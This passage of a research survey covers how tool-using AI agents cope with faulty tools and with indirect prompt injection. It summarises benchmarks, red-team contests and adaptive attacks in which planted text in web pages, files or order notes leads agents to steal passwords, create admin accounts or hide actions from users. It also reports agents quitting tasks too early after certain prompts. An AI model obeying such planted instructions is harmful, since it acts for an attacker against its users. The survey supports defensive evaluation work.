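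Robustness is therefore best explained by several causes. Training on attacks has the strongest support because it worked at every model size Howe and colleagues trained, although mainly against attacks similar to those used in training. Size seems to help mostly by letting a model learn more from each attacked example. Reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule to an input it has interpreted correctly, but the experiments give much less reason to expect a benefit when the rule is vague or the attacker controls what the model thinks about.

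## Tool-using systems under ordinary faults

Most of the experiments so far gave a model one input and judged one answer. A tool-using system makes a series of decisions, and any of them can go wrong without an attacker, for example because a request is vague, a tool returns half the data or a server is busy. Current models handle many obvious faults well if they can retry, but they do worse when a faulty result looks normal. A system may also fail at a task it has completed before.

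### Where a tool call can go wrong

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop, "refund the blue shoes from my last order pls". The customer may have ordered something else since buying the shoes, so "last order" is unclear. The shop may have two tools, "refund" and "refund_fast", the second of which works only for gift cards. Even with the right tool, the model may enter the price of the whole order instead of the price of the shoes. The order record may come back with the price missing. The refund tool may also time out after paying the customer, so trying again could pay them twice.

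*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduced faults at each of these points and tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, on a total of 15,456 test items. Its simulated tools always gave the same output for the same arguments, so no failure could come from a real service being down.

| What the testers changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
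| Wording of the request | 77.3% |
| Timeouts and other runtime problems | 68.8% |
| Data returned by the tool | 45.5% |

The models handled unfamiliar tool names well but got fewer than half the items right when a tool returned damaged, incomplete or misleading data.

However, some of those items had no good answer. The hardest kind removed evidence from the returned data, and the models got only 14.2% of these items right. A person who checked 60 of them could recover at least part of the answer in 41, but in only 7 of the 20 with the most evidence missing. Leaving out this kind of item would raise average success with altered data to about 56%, still the lowest figure in the table.

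Two faults together usually did more damage than either alone. Across five pairs of medium-strength faults, success averaged 44.8%, compared with 62.1% with only the more harmful fault in each pair.

An error at one stage often becomes visible only at a later one. If the model picks the wrong refund tool, a developer may notice a wrong argument, because the correct tool expects different arguments. Zheng and colleagues traced about 90% of the failures on reworded requests to choosing the wrong tool. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reason step by step about arguments therefore didn't help, and it got 21 of 30 such tasks right with or without that instruction. On 30 tasks with altered tool names, where the diagnosis also pointed to the choice of tool, adding aliases next to the names raised its score from 21 to 30.

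### How errors compound

Small error rates add up over many steps, as in the earlier example of a 20-step task. With independent steps and no repairs, a success rate of 99% per step gives 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, over 50 steps, and 99.9% gives about 95%. More generally, the longest task that a system can complete with success rate *s* has

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps, where *p* is the success rate per step. For *s* = 50%, *H* is about 69 steps if *p* is 99% and about 693 if *p* is 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in step accuracy can matter a great deal. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% looks barely better on a test of single steps, but it can handle tasks ten times as long.

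In real tasks, later steps depend on earlier ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how a system can store an early mistake, such as a wrong ID, and reuse it as if it were correct. The later steps may then be consistent with one another but all wrong.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of different lengths, in 23,392 runs. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. The long tasks were about four times as long, so if errors were independent, the model would have completed about 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them. It completed 22.2%. The paper concludes that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent.

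That conclusion doesn't fit the average of the ten models. They completed 76.3% of short tasks. From that rate, the same calculation predicts roughly 34% on long tasks, or slightly more after allowing for differences between models, but they completed 50.5% of long tasks and 52.1% of very long ones. Evidently, errors spread in some models, while the completion rates of others fall much less than the calculation predicts.

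Repair is one likely reason. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. Suppose that at each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, while a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently and a probability *r* of becoming clean again. After 50 steps, 22% of runs are clean if *r* is zero, compared with 84% if *r* is 50%, even though the chance of an error at each clean step is the same.

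The simple calculation also treats every step as equally important. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes this for tokens, arguing that only about 5–10% of them depend on distant context and that reliability depends on a few decisions. If only 5 of a system's 50 steps could ruin a task, a 99% success rate per step would give 95% overall instead of 61%. Errors in tool calls may be more serious than errors in tokens, since a wrong order number is much more likely to ruin a refund than a misspelled word is to ruin a paragraph.

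### Passing once and passing every time

*Consistency* is whether a system gives the same outcome when someone runs the same task again. Researchers often assess it by comparing two measures. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that the system completes at least once in *k* runs, and *pass^k* is the share that it completes in all *k* runs. If every run of every task has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

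pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

If a system has an 80% chance of completing any task on each independent attempt, it has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and a 51.2% chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3). A system that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 80% on both measures. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run several attempts through a set of tests and keep one that works. Pass^k is more relevant to a refund system, because each customer gets only one attempt.

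In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models three times on each of a large set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at least once on nearly the same share of text-based tasks (pass@3 of 82.4% and 82.9%), but they succeeded all three times on 70.4% and 57.8% (pass^3). Someone choosing between them on pass@3 alone would have missed this 12.6-point difference in reliability.

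The team then made tool calls randomly fail or respond slowly, at rates of up to 60%. Pass@3 barely changed, while pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, but its pass^3 score on these tasks still fell from 70.8% to 56.5%.

The 24-point fall in pass^3 overstates the effect on someone who runs each task once, because it can come from a fall of only about 10 points in the success rate of a single run. If faults reduce that rate from 95% to 85%, pass^3 drops from 86% to 61%, while pass@3 stays above 99%.

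### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues examined whether models have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web pages, files and calculations. In τ-bench, the system acts as a customer service agent for an airline. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

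Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the request, changed the format of data such as dates and field names, or made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2. The overall reliability score was the average of consistency, robustness to these changes, and how well a model's stated confidence predicted its success.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most models scored close to the maximum for tolerating faults and format changes, and this tolerance did not vary systematically with task difficulty. Newer models' average confidence matched their average success better than older models' did, but on GAIA their confidence was no better at distinguishing the tasks they would fail from those they would complete.

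Most leading models lost little accuracy when airline requests were reworded, but several lost a lot when GAIA questions were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because the airline tasks allow only a few sensible actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question can lead to a completely different web search.

The rewordings themselves, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of hurried users, may have caused some of the loss. In one published example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. A rewording names Paris, which makes the question easier. If other rewordings dropped a detail, they would have made the question harder, and because GAIA matches answers strictly, a model that misunderstood the question would be unlikely to get credit.

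The team's consistency measure also makes progress look slower. For each task, the score is (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of the five runs that succeeded, so a model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. If an old model always fails at a task and a new model completes it in three runs out of five, the new model is more useful but scores only 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues note that some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they kept failing them. Pass^k avoids this because a task that a model always fails adds nothing to its score.

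Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In *Claw-Eval*, for example, the average scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were about 3 points apart, but their pass^3 scores were more than 12 points apart. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that completes every task is consistent by definition, but reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. The case for measuring reliability separately is weaker for faults that most models already handle.

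The study is also limited to two benchmarks with one harness each, and the result of a single τ-bench task changes accuracy by almost 4 points. Where possible, the team used the setting that makes a model's output vary least, which may overstate its reliability in normal use. They acknowledge that their choice of measures and how to combine them is partly subjective.

### Misleading tools and failed calls

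*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses from faults. The researchers applied 22 kinds of change, each based on a reported software bug or a published finding, to 199 single-request tasks. They tested 21 models, all of which, except OpenAI's o4-mini, were open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

| Change | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typing errors and reworded requests or tool descriptions | Under 5 points |
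| Extra tools with the same name or a similar function | 10–20 points |
| Misleading information about tools | About 40 points |
| An error message in response to the first call | About 30 points |

The misleading information concerned attributes such as a tool's cost or speed. Models often chose a rival tool because its name suggested it was cheap or fast, even when its description listed a higher cost. This is a harder test than the changes to tool names and descriptions in *ToolRobustBench*, which lowered the models' scores by only 6 points. A rival called "refund_fast" gives the model a reason to choose the wrong tool, rather than just making the right one harder to recognise, as an unfamiliar name does.

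The two benchmarks use the word "observations" for different things. In *AgentRobustBench*, it means the request and the descriptions that a model reads before it acts, and faults there did the least harm. In *ToolRobustBench*, it means the data that a tool returns afterwards, and faults there did the most harm. Both results are plausible, because a model can usually work out what "refnud" means but may have no way to work out a missing price.

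Larger models were not reliably better at handling error messages. After an error, Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters had accuracies of about 38%, 50% and 38%. The largest was more accurate than the smallest on ordinary tasks, but no more accurate when the first call failed.

Zhou and colleagues gave full credit for a correct second call and none for giving up. This scoring is sensible after a timeout but questionable when the error is a denial of permission. *ToolRobustBench* treats such errors as ones the system usually shouldn't retry, and most employers would agree. A small part of the 30-point loss may therefore come from systems that were right to stop.

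The team also tried to train a model to cope better. In a recipe for training a 3-billion-parameter model to use tools, they replaced the roughly 4,000 ordinary examples with altered ones. These contained noisy text, confusing extra tools and misleading information, but no error messages. After this training, misleading information lowered the model's accuracy by 33 points instead of 45, and accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

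More surprisingly, the loss from error messages fell from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although this training included no error messages. The model gave up about 240 times, compared with 380 for the model trained on ordinary examples, but it made about 462 wrong calls, compared with 428. It seems to have learned to keep trying more than to understand the errors. The result is hopeful because protection in the attack experiments carried over mainly to similar attacks, but it comes from one small model and tasks with a single request.

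### Faults chosen to do damage

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on longer tasks, including customer service and questions that require several searches. The models lost an average of 20.8% of their original scores. Faulty tools did more harm than vague or contradictory users. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61% with faulty tools and to 72% with difficult users. Complete failures were the most harmful tool faults, and faults in the middle of a task usually did more damage than faults near the beginning or end.

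The types of fault came from records of real use, but another AI model generated the individual faults. The team tuned that model's instructions to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference system while leaving the task solvable. Real servers fail often, but their faults aren't selected for the damage they do. The 20.8% loss is therefore probably higher than the same models would suffer if faults of the same types occurred at random.

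Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness to noise are not closely related. They saw reasoning models treat faulty data as important and build elaborate arguments on it. However, among the models they tested both with and without reasoning, some coped better with faults when reasoning. With faulty tools on τ²-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 71% to 48% without reasoning, and from 73% to 57% with it. Reasoning helped GLM-4.6 similarly but did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rabanser and colleagues also found reasoning models generally more reliable, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

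### Why tests of the same fault disagree

A timeout or a busy server is almost harmless in one study and costs 30 points in another. Part of the explanation is how often the model has to deal with the fault. Rabanser and colleagues made 20% of calls fail. In their published pseudocode, however, the software around the tool then makes up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it returns an error. The share of calls in which the model sees an error is

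0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. If the experiment ran this way, a system making ten calls would see no error at all in about four runs out of five. The near-perfect scores may therefore reflect the harness as much as the models.

In *AgentRobustBench*, the first call always fails and the model gets one more turn. *Claw-Eval* has a high rate of faults but lets the system keep trying. At the highest rate, about 42% of calls returned an error and another 18% were only delayed. The chance of three errors in a row is 0.42³, or about 7%, so a system that keeps retrying will usually complete the call.

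*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) measured how much a retry helps. The systems had to read files, create an issue and write a report in a working copy of GitLab, an application for managing software projects. When GitLab's tools returned "too many requests" errors, GPT-4o mini fully completed 21 of 48 tasks. With one automatic retry by the harness, it fully completed 46.

Stronger models needed less help. In later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case for which Gupta had a result. This supports the view that models can handle simple faults once they are capable enough, at least in short tasks where the instructions supply the exact text to write. None of the other fault tests described here includes a model as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol, so the losses in those tests may overstate the problem for the best current systems.

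Advice about recovering from faults helped less than a neutral reminder to continue. GPT-4o mini completed 142 of 216 tasks after the reminder, but only 124 after the advice, which listed the unfinished steps and ended, "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." In 20 cases, the model succeeded with the reminder but failed with the advice. In each of these failures, it had met a temporary limit, made no further calls and reported that it couldn't finish. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 17 tasks without the advice but failed them with it, and there were no tasks that it completed only with the advice. A developer who adds such advice to a prompt should test whether it makes the system give up too early.

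Automatic retries also don't help when a fault looks like success, because there is no error to trigger them. In another of Gupta's tests, the system received a forged confirmation of its work when no check had taken place. GPT-4o mini produced the right files and issues all 24 times, but met the full requirements, which included a real check, only once. It met them 3 times with automatic retries available, but the harness never retried, so retries can't explain the difference. Adding a turn with a neutral message raised the number to 23, perhaps because the message suggested that something was missing.

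A system's ability to recover from false data also depends on what it sees next. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the truth before the false data affects the system's actions, afterwards, or not at all. If the shop's order record gives the wrong price for the blue shoes, a payment record with the right price can prevent a wrong refund, but only if the system reads it before sending the money.

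## Tool-using systems under attack through what they read

In the online shop example, the order record gave the wrong price by accident, but an attacker can also put misleading text there on purpose. If the shop lets customers add a note to an order, someone could use the note to tell the assistant to refund a different order, and the assistant would read it while handling a routine request. This kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, works far less often against the newest models than against those of a year ago. But attackers who can revise their text and keep trying still succeed in some scenarios against the best model researchers have tested this way, and in nearly all scenarios against many others.

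### Instructions and data in the same text

A well-written ordinary program keeps commands separate from data. It copies a customer's note into a database and never acts on it, whatever the note contains. A language model receives the note in the same text as its instructions. The software around the model can mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority than text returned by a tool. But the model learns this distinction from examples, and nothing in its design enforces it.

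The model cannot ignore every instruction it finds, because the user may want some of them followed. A programmer who asks for help installing a package, for example, wants the system to follow the steps in the package's documentation. But an attacker who can edit the documentation can add a step that may look just like the others.

A model can recognise an attack when that is its only task and still obey it while doing something else. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models web pages containing planted instructions, most of which came from real websites. Each model carried out a task on the page and, in a separate test, judged whether the page contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the planted instructions, it flagged the page in the other test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged the page and followed the instructions on about 20% of pages,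 compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

### A contest with 464 attackers

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the model had tools for jobs such as shopping and finance; in 15, it worked on code; and in 8, it operated a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took a particular harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its reply.

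The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often in scenarios with general tools (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). But at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The concealment rule lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the rules in only about half of those. The other half still matter in practice, because leaking a customer list harms a company even if its assistant reports the leak honestly.

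In other ways, the contest favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. The organisers asked developers to switch off additional filters, and most of the models ran without reasoning. Real attackers usually know much less about their target. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. That claim seems too strong, because the concealment rule lowers the rates and a more skilled attacker could do better than the average contestant.

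Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5, which suggests that attacks that work on weak models are a poor test of strong ones.

The reruns included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been available to contestants. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against it and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this improvement is probably real, but the comparison favors Gemini 3 Pro, because some attacks were chosen for having worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none were chosen that way against Gemini 3 Pro. AdvGLUE gave newer models the same kind of advantage.

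### Finishing the user's task and the attacker's

An attack can succeed while the system still does its job. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and deploying software. They planted 56 attacks in places that a system would read while working, including file names, settings and the output of other programs. The attackers' goals included stealing passwords and creating administrator accounts. Across 26,220 runs without defences, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded.

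Against GPT-5, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs, yet the model finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. Even if every unfinished run was also a successful attack, the share of runs in which both the user and the attacker got what they wanted would be at least

26.3% + 94.3% − 100% = 20.6%

GPT-5 often carried out the planted instructions as if they were necessary steps in the user's task. Task utility, the share of the user's tasks that a system completes, was no lower under attack than without it (92.5%), so checking only whether the work was done would not have revealed the attack.

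An attacker who can't control a system may still make it less useful. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of tasks it finished fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. The 75.0% figure comes from only 40 runs and has a margin of error of about 13 points, though a fall of 22 points is probably not just chance.

Some systems have low attack success rates for reasons other than robustness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the study, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short, and a system that stops early may never reach the planted instruction.

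The rates also depend on the judge, GPT-4o mini, which tended to miss successful attacks that people recognised. For GPT-5.4, the judge counted 12.6% of attacks as successes, while automatic checks for concrete traces, such as stolen files or altered passwords, counted 19.6%. The average of 19.6% across all models is therefore rough and may be too low.

### Capability and resistance

There is only weak evidence that more capable models are harder to attack, so developers cannot assume that the problem will disappear as models improve. In the contest, the correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, was −0.31 (*p* = 0.3). In INFUSE, the correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28 across 16 of the models. Each correlation would account for only 8–10% of the variation in attack success rate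 between models.

These studies could easily have missed a moderate link between ability and resistance. With 13 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Still, models with similar ability can differ in resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but contestants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

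Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better in the contest. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and later Claude models don't follow it. In the browser tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, attacks succeeded at least once in 71 of 129 scenarios against Claude Mythos 5, but in only 9 against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. Within OpenAI's family, INFUSE found GPT-5 easier to attack than both the newer GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano.

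These results fit the earlier experiments on size and training. A more capable model may be better at distinguishing legitimate instructions from an attacker's, but it is also better at carrying out any instructions it follows, including the attacker's. Developers have to train models to make this distinction.

### Defences and a change of harness

Nguyen and colleagues tested five defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks on which the models had been especially vulnerable. Without a defence, 58.2% of these attacks succeeded.

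| Defence | Attack success rate per run |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Telling the model not to follow instructions in what it reads | 14.3% |
| Labels marking where outside text begins and ends | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing the outside text | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a separate safety filter | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, another safety filter | 44.0% |

The warning was the easiest defence to add and worked best. A general warning had not helped GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, probably because knowing that a film review might be altered doesn't help a model to read it. The warning here gives the model a clear rule, and longer reasoning also helped in the thinking-time experiments when the rule was clear. The two filters probably did badly because their developers built them to catch harmful conversations, whereas a planted instruction to change a settings file can look like ordinary technical text.

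The defences' effect on useful work depended on the model. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rose by 42.4 percentage points, perhaps because it no longer abandoned its tasks for the attacker's. GPT-4o mini's rose by 8.6 points, while Gemma 3 12B's fell by 16.9. The labels lowered completion by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 points for GPT-4o mini. Paraphrasing made attacks slightly more successful against two of the five models. A developer therefore can't choose a defence from the average alone.

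In the same study, the success of an attack depended heavily on the harness. The main tests used a simple harness in which the model issues one command at a time. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded there and repeated them, with the same models, in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding products. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again, and the rate ranged from 9.3% to 35.7% across pairs of model and product.

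This doesn't mean that the products block 78% of attacks. The researchers had selected combinations that worked at least once, and some of those would have failed on a second try even in the original harness. Dziemian and colleagues saw such failures when they reran successful attacks on the same models. If only 60% would have worked again in the original harness, for example, changing the harness would have reduced successful attacks by 63%. Some attacks may also have failed because the system performed poorly in general. GPT-4o mini completed only 20.5% of the user's tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI. The researchers also couldn't have found attacks that work only in the new harnesses, because they repeated only those that had worked in the old one.

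### What developers report

The newest models resist contest attacks much better. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan contest, chosen because they worked on several models. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
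| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than a series of 15 attempts against Opus 5. Sol was hardly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models as the public gets them, which should, if anything, favour the other companies' models.

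Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reported that the model was the company's most robust on an expanded version of this test, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The test included a safety filter that can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8, so the result describes the whole product, and Opus 4.8 may have resisted some of the attacks.

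Anthropic's browser tests show how much a product's other safeguards can add. Professional attackers prepared the tests' attacks, with ten attempts allowed in each of the 129 scenarios. The figures below are for models that reason before acting. "Auto mode" combines a check on what the model reads with a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
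|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

With auto mode on, the choice of model made almost no difference. Mythos 5 was easy to attack on its own, but the safeguards protected it about as well as they protected Sonnet 5. Reasoning had mixed effects on Opus 4.8, making it easier to attack in the browser (31.5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 17.8% without reasoning) but harder when coding (7.03%, compared with 17.44%).

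Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as about 2.3%, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for easy questions. This limit applies only to similar scenarios and attackers of similar skill.

### Why 200 attempts are not 200 separate chances

Developers' figures can look contradictory because some count attempts and others count scenarios. VentureBeat highlighted early 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. No attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% when attackers had 200 attempts.

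If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, then by the pass@k formula the chance of at least one success would be 98% for 20 attempts and almost 100% for 200. The measured 78.6% is well below that, so the attempts can't all have had the same independent chance of success.

The likely reason is that scenarios differ. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario *i*, and let there be *n* scenarios. The expected share of scenarios with at least one success in *k* attempts is then

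(1/*n*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*]

This is lower than the simple calculation gives unless every scenario has the same *pᵢ*. Anthropic's later computer tests have 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14. If 3 scenarios were impossible to break and attacks on each of the other 11 succeeded 22.7% of the time, the average success rate would be 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% after 200 attempts, and the latter matches the observed rate.

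The figures for newer models show the same pattern. All of these are for models that reason first and have no additional safeguards.

| Test | Success per attempt | Expected share of scenarios if attempts were independent | Actual share of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, computer use, 200 attempts | 7.14% | about 100% | 50% (7 of 14) |
| Opus 5, computer use, 200 attempts | 0.54% | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
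| Opus 5, coding, 200 attempts | 0.56% | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
| Opus 5, browser, 10 attempts | 3.70% | 31% | 9% (11 of 129) |

In the computer tests, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks on Opus 5 came from a single scenario. In the coding tests, the success rate per attempt was almost identical, but the successes were spread over 13 scenarios. For a company deciding where to use the model, the computer tests' average of 0.54% greatly understates the risk if its task resembles the one weak scenario, and overstates it if the task resembles any of the other 13 computer scenarios.

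On average, repeated attempts are therefore less dangerous than simple multiplication suggests. But a patient attacker loses nothing by failing in well-defended scenarios, and can keep reusing whatever works in the others.

### Attackers that revise their text

An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises in response to the model or defence it faces. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks raised success rates from nearly zero to over 90% against twelve defences that had looked strong on fixed tests.

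Chen and colleagues measured the difference on current models. They started with the instructions planted on web pages and had an automated attacker revise them after each failure, up to 63 times, based on the target's response. The table shows the share of 1,024 tasks on which the attacker reached its goal.

| Target | Original attack | Within 64 attempts, with revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
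| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

On the original attacks, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look about equally safe. When the attacker revised its attacks, it succeeded on nearly 50% more tasks against Kimi K2 than against GPT-5.5. Testing with fixed attacks therefore misstated the risk and hid a large difference between the models.

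Part of the rise comes from having 64 attempts instead of one, and the table doesn't separate that from the benefit of revising. Against Sonnet 5, the attacker changed the model's answer on 40.57% of the tasks where that was the goal, but succeeded on only 7.90% of those that required an action, such as altering a file or sending a message. A false answer can be harmful too, but a person has some chance to check it before using it.

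Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested newer models with a stronger automated attacker. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutoring session. They chose harmless actions to test whether the model considers where an instruction comes from, separately from whether it recognises danger. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once.

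| Model under attack | 150 attempts, attacker is Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 attempts, attacker is Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 attempts, attacker is Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is by far the hardest to attack, and a test with only the weaker attacker would have given it a perfect score. A test that stopped at 150 attempts would have put its failure rate at 13% instead of 34%. Attackers and defenders can both use new models, so a score measured with last year's attacker soon becomes outdated. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do well on standard tests of ability, yet the attacker succeeded against them in almost every scenario.

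These scenarios may make the models look more vulnerable than they are in practice. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's defences outside the model, and a model tricked into a harmless action might well refuse a harmful one. On the second point, they argue that attackers can sometimes combine steps that each look harmless, as when a program copies files, encrypts the copies and deletes the originals. With Google's outside defences on, and with scenarios from an older benchmark, a similar method succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. That test also used a weaker attacker and far fewer attempts, so it doesn't show how much the defences themselves helped.

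### Is the problem nearly solved?

There is a reasonable case that at least the leading models now resist most attacks hidden in what they read. Anthropic reports that Claude models have reached the top of most public tests of this resistance. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Progress has also been quick. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, compared with 81 for its predecessor. Most tests also give attackers hundreds of attempts and full knowledge of the task, which few real attackers have.

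Much of this evidence comes from attacks written for other models. In Anthropic's coding tests, the attacking program, Gray Swan's Shade, trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models, so Opus 5 faced attacks tuned to its predecessors. The browser scenarios contain attacks prepared in advance. A low attack success rate on such tests is good evidence that old attacks no longer work, but much weaker evidence that the new model would resist an attacker who studies it and its safeguards.

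In coding tests, attacks succeeded on 0% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, but on 7–17% of attempts against the newer Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's July tests. The later tests may well have used harder scenarios and a better attacker. If so, the earlier 0% was due as much to the limits of the test as to the strength of the model.

Comparisons between developers need similar care. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also uses Shade, warns that its attacker trained against Claude models, which could make other companies' models look safer than they are. Anthropic's and Google's comparisons each rank the company's own model first, and Google's includes no models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Both results may be correct, but no published test has yet run the same strong adaptive attacker against the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

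On this evidence, the best models have become very good at resisting existing attacks, but developers have not shown that these models can resist a capable attacker who keeps revising the attack. For most users, resistance to existing attacks matters more, because a typical planted instruction is probably an old one that its author never tested on their assistant. It matters less to a bank or a government department, because an attacker may be willing to make 300 attempts against a target like that.

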